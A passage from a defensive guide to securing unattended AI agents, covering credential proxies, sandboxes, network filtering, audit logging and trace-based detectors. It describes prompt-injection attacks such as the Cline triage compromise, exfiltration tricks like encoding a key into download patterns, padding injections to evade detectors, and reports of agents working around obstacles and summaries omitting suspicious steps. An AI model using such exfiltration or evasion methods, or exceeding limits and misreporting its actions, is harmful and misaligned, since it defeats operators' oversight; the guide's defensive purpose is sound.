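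The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is also still drafting guidance on agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol. A working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with a newer one. *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, an account by the vendor SecureW2, quotes an early version that describes permanent API keys as "an antipattern for agent identity". Operators can start replacing those keys now, because the draft's underlying standards are already widely used.

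### Credentials the agent never holds

Anyone who copies an ordinary API key can use it. NIST's *Back to the Future* adds that such keys give broad access to a service and are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. A better credential allows only a few operations on one resource and expires within minutes.

Services do not always offer permissions as narrow as the agent's task. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) describes a support agent that gives small goodwill refunds. The billing service has only one permission for making changes, which also covers large refunds, payment methods and cancellations. If someone asks the agent to refund a $10,000 order in full, the access system does not prevent it. GitHub has the same problem. RyotaK found that a job meant only to label issues could also edit and delete them. The operator should take the narrowest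 permission available and enforce the remaining limits elsewhere.

A newer standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program request a token for one specific action, such as a $2,000 refund to a named customer. Another, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties a token to a private key, so a thief who copies the token without the key cannot use it. Neither stops a hijacked agent from misusing a token it already holds.

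The agent doesn't need to hold a token at all if a credential proxy makes its requests. Labelling an issue would then work like this:

1. The agent asks to label issue 412 as a "bug" and sends no credential.
2. The proxy establishes which agent is asking and checks the request against that agent's policy.
3. It obtains a short-lived token for the project, attaches it and sends the request to GitHub.
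4. It returns GitHub's response with any credential removed.

An injected instruction to reveal the token fails because the agent does not have it. Thakker points out that when a service accepts only permanent keys, a proxy is the only way to keep the key from the agent.

Credential proxies can introduce risks of their own. A proxy that adds credentials to whatever the agent sends is a confused deputy, meaning it can be tricked into misusing its authority, so it must check the operation, resource and destination of each request. If a proxy instead forwards the caller's own token, an attacker could steal the token from any service that receives it. If all agents share one credential behind the proxy, the logs cannot show which agent acted. A proxy on the agent's own machine may only have moved the secret to another place the agent can read, as Guan found with GitHub's Copilot Agent.

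### Tools and their arguments

An allowlist of tools should also limit the values that the model can put into each call. In Auth0's example, the operator stores a $50 refund limit for the support agent, and the authorisation software checks every proposed refund against it. A $75 refund fails the check and goes to a person.

Removing an argument from a tool is safer still. Malicious instructions in one issue can make an agent relabel another if the labelling tool accepts an issue number. If the software instead takes the number from the issue event that started the run, the tool can label only that issue.

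This approach fails for a shell because its single argument can be any program. Listing the permitted commands gives less protection than it appears to, since many ordinary commands can start others. The file-search command `find` can run a program on each match, and a build command runs whatever the project's build file contains. A package installer downloads strangers' code and may run it immediately, as npm did in the Cline attack. Even with install scripts switched off, the code can still run when the project loads the package.

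Blocking particular commands is weaker still. Wang and Zheng (2026), whose *Sandlock* system confines the programs that an agent runs on Linux, note that hostile code can rename or reimplement a forbidden tool. They treat the text of a command as a reason to tighten other limits, never as a barrier. Thakker still considers a short list of forbidden commands a reasonable first step for a new team, and it may well prevent accidents. But before giving an agent a shell or an installer, the operator should ask whether a stranger's program could safely run with the same files, network and credentials.

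The software that checks tool calls can also be faulty. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw's source code. They describe a permission check that runs after the action it should have prevented, and a loader that runs an add-on's setup code before checking it. Every part of such an agent runs with the same rights, so nothing stops a fault in one part from affecting the rest. This is a good reason to put the final check in a separate process with its own account.

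### Network access

Many unattended jobs need less network access than they seem to. For the nightly web digest, ordinary code can download the listed pages before the agent starts, so the agent needs a connection only to the model. A coding job can install its packages and then lose network access before the agent reads the issue. Sandlock can withdraw network access during a run, when the test program starts.

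A list of allowed addresses is too coarse a control for the connections that remain. Wang and Zheng warn that an agent allowed to reach a service's address may also reach something there that an attacker controls. For example, if the list includes a code-hosting site because the agent needs one library from it, an attacker with an account on that site can collect stolen data as an upload, a comment or a new project.

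An agent that is only allowed to download can still send data out, because a request can itself carry data. The agent can put a secret into the web address it requests, and anyone with access to the site's request logs can read it. An attacker without that access can use a public trace such as Hugging Face's download counts, as in CVE-2026-54316. A 40-character key that uses 64 possible characters contains 240 bits. If the attacker's repository held 240 files, one for each bit, the agent could reveal the whole key by downloading only the files that stand for a 1.

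An agent that contacts the model provider directly might use an attacker's API key instead of the operator's. If the provider keeps uploaded files or conversations, they would end up in the attacker's account. A proxy prevents this by removing any key the agent supplies and adding the operator's.

A more precise filter checks the type of request and the path as well as the site. To check encrypted traffic, the filter must first decrypt it, so the agent's programs have to trust a certificate that the filter issues. Sandlock leaves decryption off by default. It looks up each permitted domain name once, at the start of the run, and keeps that address throughout, so an attacker cannot redirect the agent by changing the address later. The sandbox should refuse to look up any other name, because the lookup itself can carry data to an attacker's server.

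The strongest rule allows only complete web addresses that the operator wrote in advance. An agent that must choose its own pages or search terms will always have some way to send data out, so keeping private data away from it is safer than relying on the filter.

### Where the code runs

A sandbox limits what a program can do to the machine beneath it. The main difference between the common kinds is how they treat the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, memory and the network. These approximate start-up times come from Wang and Zheng:

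| Method | What separates the agent from the host | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Restrictions that the host's kernel applies to the agent's processes, plus a supervising program | 6 ms |
| Docker container, without administrator rights | Its own view of files, processes and network, on the host's kernel | 300 ms |
| gVisor | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program | 200 ms |
| Firecracker | A small virtual machine with its own kernel | 100 ms |

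Sandlock needs no administrator rights, because recent versions of Linux let any program restrict itself and any programs it starts. Sandlock will not run on a kernel too old to enforce all its rules.

Wang and Zheng's own benchmarks compare Sandlock only with Docker, which took about 44 times as long to start. A database ran about as fast under Sandlock as without it, and at about 76 per cent of that speed in Docker. When Sandlock had to inspect each network message, it added about 35 microseconds to an exchange, which is negligible beside a call to a model. Sandlock passed all ten checks of whether it blocked and allowed the right things, but these were fixed cases rather than an attacker's attempts to escape. The results are preliminary and come from one computer, and Wang works for the company that publishes Sandlock.

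Start-up time matters most when every command gets a fresh sandbox. An agent that runs 200 commands this way would spend about a minute starting Docker containers, or just over a second with Sandlock. A scheduled job can run entirely in one virtual machine, which only has to start once. That makes a virtual machine the better default for a job that strangers can trigger, since a flaw in the host's kernel could let an attacker out of a container or Sandlock. Wang and Zheng themselves recommend a small virtual machine when mutually hostile users share a computer.

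Sandlock is still useful inside that machine for separating the stages of a job. One stage can read private files without a network connection and pass its result to another stage that has a connection but cannot open the files. Linux enforces this separation whatever the model does. A compromised stage can pass on false or secret data, so the operator also has to restrict what the stages can send each other.

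A sandbox does not protect what the operator puts inside it, such as a home directory full of keys, so the operator should include only the files the job needs and destroy the sandbox after the run. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists single-use machines among the practices that NIST and two other American agencies recommended in October 2026. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and test agents, but also for those that deploy them. They tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

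### Storage that other jobs read

Anything an agent saves outside its machine remains after the machine is destroyed, and other jobs may read it. To trace these routes, the operator can draw an arrow from each job to every place it can write, and from each place to every job that reads it. Any chain of arrows from a stranger's text to a job with powerful credentials needs attention, even if each arrow looks harmless. At Cline, the chain ran from an issue through the triage job and the build cache to the nightly release.

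The fix depends on the kind of storage:

- A job that reads outside text should have no build cache, or one that no release job can read. Different key names within one cache are not enough, because a hijacked job can write under any name. The release job should download its packages afresh and compare them with recorded hashes.
- An agent's memory should start empty on each run unless the job really needs continuity. Often a single value is enough, such as the number of the last issue it handled, and ordinary code can store that.
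- The agent should be able to read its instruction files but not change them. A job that reviews pull requests should load them from the project's approved code, since the pull request may contain altered ones.
- A queue should accept only entries in a fixed form. The job that reads it should look up anything consequential for itself, as the invoice program does with bank accounts.

Sandlock can hold all of a program's file changes in a separate layer, then keep or discard them when the program finishes. For an unattended job, the safer default is to discard everything except the expected output, such as one summary file. Discarding file changes does not undo a message the agent has already sent over the network.

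### Caps on time, money and writes

Auth0's $50 limit applies to each refund, so two hundred refunds could still add up to $10,000, the amount the limit was meant to protect. An agent therefore also needs caps on totals, such as the money it can move in a day and the number of changes it can make in a run.

The count of spending has to be kept outside the agent and cover all runs together. If ten runs start at once and each finds $50 left in the daily budget, they could spend $500. The program should reserve the amount before making a payment and return it only after confirming that the payment failed, because a request that times out may still have gone through.

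Model calls need a limit too. If one triage run costs up to 20 cents, a stranger who opens 1,000 issues overnight can cost the project $200. A limit of 100 runs a day reduces that to $20, but the stranger can use up all 100 and leave genuine reports unsorted. Adding a smaller limit for each account makes this harder, though the stranger can register more accounts. Issues beyond the limit should wait for a maintainer.

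Time limits stop a run that loops or hangs. They protect less well against attacks, because the attack on Cline may have needed only one run of a few minutes.

### The triage agent, before and after

The "before" column shows Cline's triage job, and the "after" column shows a job that sorts issues with much less authority.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Any GitHub user | Any GitHub user, up to a daily limit for each account |
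| Credentials within reach | Claude API key, token for changing issues, token for the cache | None; a proxy on another machine holds them |
| What it can read | Issues, code and any web page | The issue that started the run and a copy of the public code |
| Tools | Any shell command, file edits, web access | Read a file, choose one of seven labels, choose one of five prepared replies |
| Network | Any site | The model, through the proxy |
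| Shared storage | The project's build cache | None |
| What it can change | Any issue, and through the cache the nightly release | One label and one reply on the issue that started the run |

Each run gets five minutes on a new virtual machine. The agent returns only a label and the number of a reply. A separate program checks both, reads the issue number from the GitHub event, and sends a request to the proxy to post the label and reply.

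The operator should then go through what is left and assume that the issue's author fully controls the model:

- The right to read the issue lets the attack in. Each run handles one issue, so the attacker cannot affect how the agent sorts anyone else's.
- The code is already public, so there is nothing in it to steal. This holds only if the copy contains no private settings.
- The label can be wrong. An attacker could get a trivial complaint marked as a bug and waste a maintainer's time. The harm would be greater if another job acted on labels without a person.
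- The reply can be unsuitable, but the attacker cannot write any of it or add a link.
- Calls to the model cost money, up to the daily cap.
- The right to start the agent lets an attacker use up the allowance.

A label and a reply together can carry log₂(7 × 5) ≈ 5.1 bits. If the agent could read a secret, an attacker could extract it a few bits at a time over many issues.

None of these results is worse than a nuisance. The remaining danger is in the proxy and the checking program, which hold the permissions the agent no longer has. Both are short, ordinary programs that a developer can review and test.

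The project loses the ability Cline's agent had to research a question and answer it in its own words. A maintainer could restore part of that ability by approving drafted replies once a day.

### What tight limits cost

Limits can make legitimate work fail, as when Jing's sandbox blocked a temporary folder. Wang and Zheng similarly had to grant four common programming tools access to their temporary folders before the tools would run unmodified in Sandlock. Wang and Zheng have not yet tested a wide range of tools. These failures are easy to fix, since access to an empty temporary folder inside a disposable machine adds little risk.

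An operator can run a copy of the agent on test data, record which permissions it uses and grant only those. This method can miss permissions the job needs only occasionally. If one run in a hundred needs a certain permission, there is about a 61 per cent chance that 50 test runs will never use it. Some missing permissions will therefore show up only after launch, when the agent is refused access.

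OpenAI's agents looked for ways around obstacles when they could not finish their tasks, and NIST warns that even a tightly limited agent may exploit a weakness or find a forgotten credential. An unattended agent should therefore have an approved way to report that it cannot finish. The surrounding software should end the run after a few denied requests instead of letting the agent try every alternative.

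Maintaining these limits probably takes more work over time than setting them up. AWS describes teams that respond to each "access denied" error by adding a permission, without asking whether the job should need it. Each addition looks small, and no single review catches how much the agent's access has gradually grown. A yearly review, which is usual for employees' accounts, is too infrequent when tools and prompts change every few weeks.

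The operator can reduce this work by reviewing permissions alongside the injection tests whenever the agent's tools or prompt change. For each new permission requested, the operator again considers what a hostile input could do with it. A triage agent may go months without needing a new permission. A coding agent will need more attention, because every new dependency can add a download site, a build tool and a program that runs with the agent's rights.

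## What to log and how to reconstruct a run

Even a tightly limited agent will sometimes do something unexpected while nobody is watching. Running it again on the same input may not reproduce what happened, so the operator has to work out from records what the agent read, what it did, whose authority it used, and why the software allowed it. The ordered record of one run is called its trace. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion, and Anthropic found its three break-ins, by searching the records of runs that had ended weeks earlier.

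### The fields and who should write them

In this table, the launcher is the program that starts the run, and the tool gateway is the program that receives and executes the model's tool calls.

| Question | What to record | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| What started the run? | Trigger, sender's account, time, run identifier | Launcher |
| What did the agent read? | Source, provenance label and hash of each input, with a link to a saved copy | Launcher for the first input, tool gateway for the rest |
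| Which version ran? | Versions of the prompt, tool list and model | Launcher |
| What did it try to do? | Every tool call with its arguments and result, including refused calls | Tool gateway |
| With whose authority? | An identifier for the credential (never the credential itself), its account and its permissions | Credential proxy |
| Where did data go? | Each destination, the amount sent, and refused connections | Network proxy |
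| Why was it allowed? | The decision, the rule and policy version behind it, and any person who approved it | Policy check |
| What changed? | The old and new values, and the identifier that the outside service returned | The program that makes the change |

The saved copy matters because outside text can change after the agent reads it, as the title of Cline's issue #8904 did. The hash lets an investigator confirm that the saved copy matches the text the agent received.

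Providers may also serve a different model version from the one a program requests. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of a proposed common format for these records, therefore has separate fields for the requested model and the model that responded.

A sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) links a tool call to its session, the agent's plan and the token that authorised it. An investigator can then find which calls used a particular token after the plan changed. The entry also includes the policy version and a hash of the context behind the decision, so she can check why the software allowed the call.

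How much to log depends on the job. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tracing methods, says that a record of each run is enough for a coarse audit, but that high-impact tool use may require tracking where each argument came from. An unattended agent that reads untrusted text usually needs this tracking, because an attack may change only one argument of an otherwise normal tool call.

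### Why the agent's own account is not enough

An agent's explanation of what happened can be wrong. Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that he could not restore his database, but he then restored it. The explanation is also model output, so injected text can shape it as easily as it shapes a tool call. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), a study of how investigators reconstruct agent runs, gives the example of a disputed bank transfer. A tool log can establish which account number the agent submitted and what the bank's system returned, while the explanation establishes only what the agent said about the transfer.

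The agent's explanation of its actions is still worth keeping, marked as the agent's claim. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend checking agents' reports against system logs and looking for differences between stated intentions and actual behaviour.

Tool logs have gaps too. At Cline, a log of tool calls would have shown the command that installed the attacker's package but not what the package's script did next. Only machine and network records could have shown that, so the operator also needs those records for any tool that can run code.

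### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent with broad permissions can erase the evidence of its own run. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve every request to delete a log.

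The components in the table can send their entries to a log service that runs under a separate account. Their credentials should let them add entries but not change or delete any. They should send each entry immediately, since an attacker who takes over the agent's machine can alter any entries still stored there. A component should record the request before a consequential action and the result afterwards. If the log service doesn't respond, the action should wait. Otherwise an attacker could overload the service and then act without leaving a record.

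These rules don't stop a compromised component from adding false entries, which is another reason to run the gateway and proxies outside the agent's machine. An outsider may also be able to forge an entry if the software writes their text directly to a plain text log, because a line break in an issue title can start what looks like a new entry. Storing each value in its own structured field prevents this.

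A hash chain makes later changes detectable. Each entry includes a hash computed from its own contents and the previous entry's hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Anyone who alters entry 40 must recompute the hash of every later entry. Someone with full control of the log could do that, so the operator regularly copies the latest hash to a place that the log's keeper can't change. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain for this purpose. A copy held by another organisation would also work if that organisation is trustworthy. The chain shows only that nobody has changed the entries since the last copy, not that they were true when a component wrote them.

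Few tracing systems seem to protect logs against later changes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* calls this protection the least developed feature of the work it reviewed, and concludes that a trace is only as trustworthy as whoever holds it. For an internal triage job, a separate account with locked storage is probably enough. A hash chain is more useful when customers or regulators have to rely on a log that the operator keeps.

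### One identifier for the whole run

A triage run may produce entries in five or six logs. The launcher should create a random identifier for each run, and every component should attach it to its entries. A sub-agent keeps the run's identifier and also gets its own, along with a reference to its parent. The agencies also ask for unified logs of exchanges between agents and a record of who passed which permissions to whom and when those permissions expire.

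A proxy can work out the run identifier from the connection a request arrives on. The agent should not supply the identifier, because a hijacked agent could attach its actions to someone else's run.

W3C Trace Context is a web standard for passing such an identifier from one service to the next. OpenTelemetry's rules for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, use this standard (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). Outside services may ignore the identifier, so the operator also needs to keep the request number that each service returns.

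When a run writes a note, a file or a queue entry, the software should also save the run's identifier with it, and a later run that reads the item should log that identifier as part of its source. In the attack on OpenClaw's task file, an investigator could then trace the run that obeyed the attacker back to the run that read his web page.

### The state of OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows how the spans of an agent run form a tree, with the whole run at the top and a span below it for each model call and tool call. VS Code Copilot, Codex and Claude Code can export data in OpenTelemetry's format. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability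 Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added trace export to its developer platform as a public beta in October 2026.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still unfinished, so field names can change. OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang found that on 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists the changes by version, including one that renamed the field for the model's provider. After such a change, a saved search for the old name finds no new entries and may give no error. Operators should therefore stay on one version and test their searches before upgrading.

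The default settings are a bigger problem for investigations. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells developers not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because they are often large and sensitive. Tool arguments and results are also optional, so a default trace may show that an agent read two files without showing which two. For production systems, the document recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the span.

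In the version published before the move, the span for a tool call had no field for the credential or the policy decision, so the operator has to add custom fields for them.

Many systems keep only a sample of their traces to save money, which is enough for measuring speed but not for investigating attacks. If the operator keeps a random 10 per cent of traces, the trace of any one hostile run has a 90 per cent chance of being discarded.

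### A hostile triage run, line by line

This invented trace shows the restricted triage job from the previous section, with an added tool that fetches pages from the project's documentation site. A new user has opened issue 731, which appears to report a spelling mistake in the installation guide.

| Line | Time | Written by | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:14:05 | Launcher | Run 3081 started; issue 731 opened by an account with no role in the project; prompt version 14 |
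| 2 | 02:14:06 | Launcher | Input: title and body of issue 731; untrusted; hash and saved copy |
| 3 | 02:14:11 | Tool gateway | Read the installation guide; allowed, rule 2 (public code) |
| 4 | 02:14:19 | Tool gateway | Read a sample deployment settings file; allowed, rule 2 |
| 5 | 02:14:27 | Tool gateway | Fetch a page; the address ends in 88 apparently random characters |
| 6 | 02:14:27 | Network proxy | Connection refused, rule 5 (site not on the list); nothing sent |
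| 7 | 02:14:36 | Tool gateway | Proposed the label "bug" and prepared reply 2 |
| 8 | 02:14:38 | Checking program | Both values allowed; issue number taken from line 1 |
| 9 | 02:14:39 | Credential proxy | Used token 77, limited to this project's issues; GitHub confirmed the label and reply |
| 10 | 02:14:40 | Launcher | Run ended; agent's summary: "Checked the installation guide and labelled the issue" |

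Lines 1 to 3 fit the task, since an agent checking a reported spelling mistake in the guide would open the guide. The run departed from the task at line 4, when the agent opened the deployment settings, which a spelling mistake gave it no reason to do. The policy allowed this because the file is public. The most obvious sign of trouble, the refusal, came only in line 6.

To find out why the agent opened that file, the investigator searches the saved inputs for the file's name. The name appears once, in a hidden comment in the body of the issue. The same comment contains the site in line 5. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* describes this kind of audit, which checks whether a value appears in the user's genuine request and finds the earlier outside records that contain it.

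A match shows where the agent could have found a value but doesn't prove that the text caused the action, though two unusual values from one hidden comment are strong evidence that it did. An exact-text search can miss a value that the agent has rephrased or encoded. For example, the 88 characters in line 5 match nothing until the investigator decodes them into the first line of the settings file.

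Lines 7 to 9 look normal and the label is reasonable, so a maintainer who checked only the issue would see nothing wrong. The agent's summary is accurate but leaves out lines 4 and 5. With OpenTelemetry's default settings, lines 3 and 4 would look almost identical, as two uses of the same file-reading tool.

The attacker got nothing, because the file held only sample values and the proxy blocked the request. The investigator would still search other runs for the same account, site and file name, in case an earlier attempt got further.

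### Secrets, public logs and injected text

A complete trace may contain customers' mail, employees' names and any key a tool printed, so it may be more valuable to a thief than anything the agent could reach. Filters that remove secrets by their format help but can miss encoded keys, as GitHub's scanner did. Secrets the agent never holds are much less likely to reach its log.

Deleting personal data, such as a customer's email, from a hash-chained log would break the chain. The operator can avoid this by storing the content elsewhere and chaining only its hashes. Short values such as phone numbers need a keyed hash, because anyone could recover a number from an ordinary hash by hashing every possible number and looking for a match. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, includes cryptographic proof of what was redacted.

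On a public project, anyone may be able to read the build service's logs, as they could with Cline's, and those logs can contain stolen keys, as in Guan's attack. The full trace should therefore go to private storage, and the public log should contain only the run identifier and a plain success or failure message.

Logs can also carry an injection to another agent. Suppose a nightly agent reads failed runs and suggests improvements to the triage prompt. It will read the hidden comment from issue 731, and it may have access to private traces and permission to edit the prompt. An attacker who got nothing from the triage agent then gets a second attempt on a more powerful one. Error messages, file names and account names can also contain the attacker's text.

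Outside text should keep its provenance label in the log. An agent that analyses logs can often work from times, rule numbers, tool names and counts alone. If it needs the text, a reader with no tools can examine one run at a time and return answers from a fixed list. People should view the text in a program that doesn't load images or links, since loading an image could alert the attacker that someone is investigating.

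### How much storage a trace needs

Suppose an operator has 2,000 runs a day, each with 40 calls, and each call leaves a 5 KB record:

2,000 × 40 × 5 KB = 400,000 KB, or about 400 MB a day

Over 90 days that comes to 36 GB, which fits on an ordinary memory card, so storage cost is a weak reason to leave arguments and results out of the log.

Saving the model's whole input at every call quickly increases the total, because each input includes everything from earlier calls. If each call adds 5 KB, the fortieth input is 200 KB, and a 40-call run takes 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 4,100 KB. The daily total rises to 8.2 GB, and 90 days take 738 GB. Saving each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash avoids most of the extra storage. The agencies also recommend storage-efficient logging that doesn't lose critical information.

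Keeping logs for 90 days may not be enough. That would have covered the Medicare intrusion, but Anthropic's earliest break-in was up to 16 weeks old when the company found it, so its trace might already have been gone. Keeping everything for 180 days would take 72 GB. Where privacy rules require the content to be deleted earlier, the operator can keep the times, tool names, decisions and hashes for longer. At half a kilobyte per call, a year of these takes about 15 GB.

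## Alerts, automatic stops and incident response

A complete log offers protection only if a person or program checks it soon enough to act. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, points out in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that OpenAI had all the logs of its agents' break-ins and still didn't catch them. An operator can apply fixed rules to each run, compare it with the job's usual behaviour, or have a second model read its trace. All three methods miss some attacks, and on a busy system most of their alerts can be false.

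### Fixed rules and decoy credentials

A fixed rule raises an alert when a run does something no normal run of that job should do. For the triage agent, that could be a request for a tool outside its list or a connection to an unlisted site. These rules need almost no computation, and whoever receives the alert can tell at once what happened. But they miss harm done through actions the policy permits. In the invented run 3081, a rule would flag the refused connection but not the fact that the agent read the deployment settings. If the attacker had collected the data through a permitted site, no rule would have raised an alert.

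A decoy credential is a fake key or password that no legitimate job needs, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists fake accounts, files and database records as other kinds of decoy. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes how to add decoys without disturbing the agent's work. The software that runs the tools holds the real credentials, and only the decoys appear in the text the model reads. A system such as the credential proxy or the service the key appears to belong to still has to recognise the decoy when an agent uses it.

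A decoy works best where an attacker is sure to look. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) let small language models attack a mock records service that leaked its real key on a debugging page. In an early run with decoys elsewhere on the server, the attacking agent ignored them, took the real key and exported the records.

Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another model. The agent exported the records in all 20 sessions with the leaked key and in none of the 20 without it. In the other 20, a decoy replaced the leaked key. The agent used the decoy in 19 of these sessions and the service cut it off; it exported nothing in any of the 20. Removing the leaked key was enough to prevent the theft, but the decoy also triggered a fast alert that identified the attacker.

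Decoys are less reliable with agents than with people. In a later test, an agent doing legitimate work used a decoy it found instead of the correct key in its instructions, and lost its access. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that some attacking agents also skip machines they suspect are decoys.

### Departures from a job's normal behaviour

A job that runs every day has a usual duration, number of tool calls and amount of outgoing data. If a triage run normally makes three to eight calls, a run with 60 deserves attention even if the policy allowed every call. AISI's security team discovered its agents' activity through an unusual flow of outgoing data. Counts also reveal ordinary faults. *TrajAD* (2026) lists endless loops, invented arguments and redundant actions among agents' common failures, and its method halts a run before the next step when it detects a failure.

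A small attack can stay within the normal range. One wrong label or one stolen 40-character key hardly changes any count.

Attackers can also alter what a detector measures. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained a detector on the tools each run used and features such as the lengths of the run and its tool results. It caught 77.1 per cent of hijacked runs, but only 3.3 per cent after the researchers added 1,200 characters to each injected text. They did not check whether the longer injections would still fool an agent.

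Legitimate changes to an agent's tools, prompt or workload can cause false alarms. When all the tools in the test were unfamiliar to the detector, it flagged 65.7 per cent of harmless runs, up from 19.2 per cent. An operator should therefore measure normal behaviour again after any such change. Someone should check the runs used for this, because an attack already under way would otherwise count as normal.

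### A second model that reads traces

A second model may be able to detect actions that don't make sense for the task, which rules and counts can't do. AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, gives a model the user's request and the agent's tool calls and has it check whether the latest call serves a goal that the user did not set. It leaves out the tool results, which is where injected text usually arrives. A monitor of this kind might have flagged that run 3081 had no need for deployment settings to deal with a spelling mistake.

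Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck and their own detectors on complete runs from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDrift. The AgentDojo runs were recorded from real models, while the AgentDrift runs are synthetic and include harmless ones designed to look suspicious.

| Detector | Benchmark | Hijacked runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | False alarms per 10,000 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
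| Tools used and run features | AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | 1,920 |
| The same, plus the order of calls | AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 450 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 1,730 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 380 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 3,130 |

The false-alarm rate differed eightfold between the two benchmarks, even with the same model and instructions. An operator therefore can't use either figure to predict the rate for a particular job, and has to measure it on runs of that job.

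OpenAI reports far fewer alerts from a monitor that reads its internal coding agents' traces. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, or at most about one per 10,000 runs. Many of those alerts came from deliberate tests. OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, but this leaves out cases that both missed. The monitor reads a run after it has ended, so it cannot prevent harm in that run.

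### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an operator has 10,000 runs a day, one of which is hostile. A detector catches 90 per cent of hostile runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day it produces 0.9 real alerts and 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false ones. Of about 101 alerts, fewer than 1 per cent are real. In general, if a share p of runs is hostile, the detector catches a share d of those and it flags a share f of the harmless ones, then

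share of alerts that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Checking 101 alerts at five minutes each takes more than eight hours, and almost all of them will be false alarms. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore a system or switch it off.

Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that the false-alarm rate is what limits intrusion detection systems. The calculation below supports him, since lowering the false-alarm rate improves the result far more than perfect detection, which barely helps.

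| Alert | Hostile runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector above | 90% | 1% | 101 | 0.9% |
| The same with perfect detection | 100% | 1% | 101 | 1.0% |
| The same with a hundredth of the false alarms | 90% | 0.01% | 1.9 | 47% |
| A fixed rule on a rare event, such as use of a decoy | 50% | 0.001% | 0.6 | 83% |
| Two independent detectors that must both flag the run | 81% | 0.01% | 1.8 | 45% |
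| Two detectors that share 30% of their false alarms | 81% | 0.3% | 31 | 2.6% |

The fixed rule misses half the attacks in this example, but someone can investigate every alert it raises. Its false-alarm rate is an assumption that a short trial cannot confirm. If 3,000 normal runs never trigger the rule, the true rate could still be about 0.1 per cent, which would mean ten false alarms a day.

Combining two detectors helps only if they make different mistakes. If an unusually long bug report slows a run and also causes a second model to flag it as suspicious, the two alerts share a cause and amount to one piece of evidence. A monitor that measures outgoing data and a decoy credential are more likely to make independent mistakes than two models reading the same trace.

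According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarises Anthropic's tests of its auto mode, the classifier's first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6 per cent of the actions it should have stopped. Adding a second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised the misses to 17 per cent.

Published evaluations usually don't show how many false alerts a detector would raise when attacks are rare. In the eleven studies of trace detectors that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the mixed test sets. When Abbasi and colleagues assumed that only 2 per cent of runs were hostile, their detector based on tools and run features raised about 12 false alerts for every true one.

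False alarms become more likely when a detector screens each tool result instead of each run. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless results, independently, it will flag about 33 per cent of harmless runs with 40 results. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen injection detectors on harmless tool results. One of them, PIGuard, flagged 29.5 per cent of the 339 results from AgentDojo and would have stopped 59.8 per cent of the tasks. One result it flagged said only that a password had been updated. The best detector flagged none of the 339.

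Liu found that detectors with few false alarms on one agent benchmark also tended to have few on another, but their ranking by attacks caught on one benchmark was a poor predictor of their ranking on the other. Published false-alarm rates are therefore a better basis than published detection rates for choosing among these detectors, if the false-alarm rates were measured on agents' tool results rather than general text.

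A smaller operator with 100 runs a day and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate gets one false alarm a day, which a maintainer can easily check. The share of real alerts also rises when an attacker keeps trying. If one account opens 50 hostile issues in a day, the detector above produces 45 real alerts and about 100 false ones. Grouping alerts by sender would put the real ones at the top of the list.

### Which alerts should stop a run

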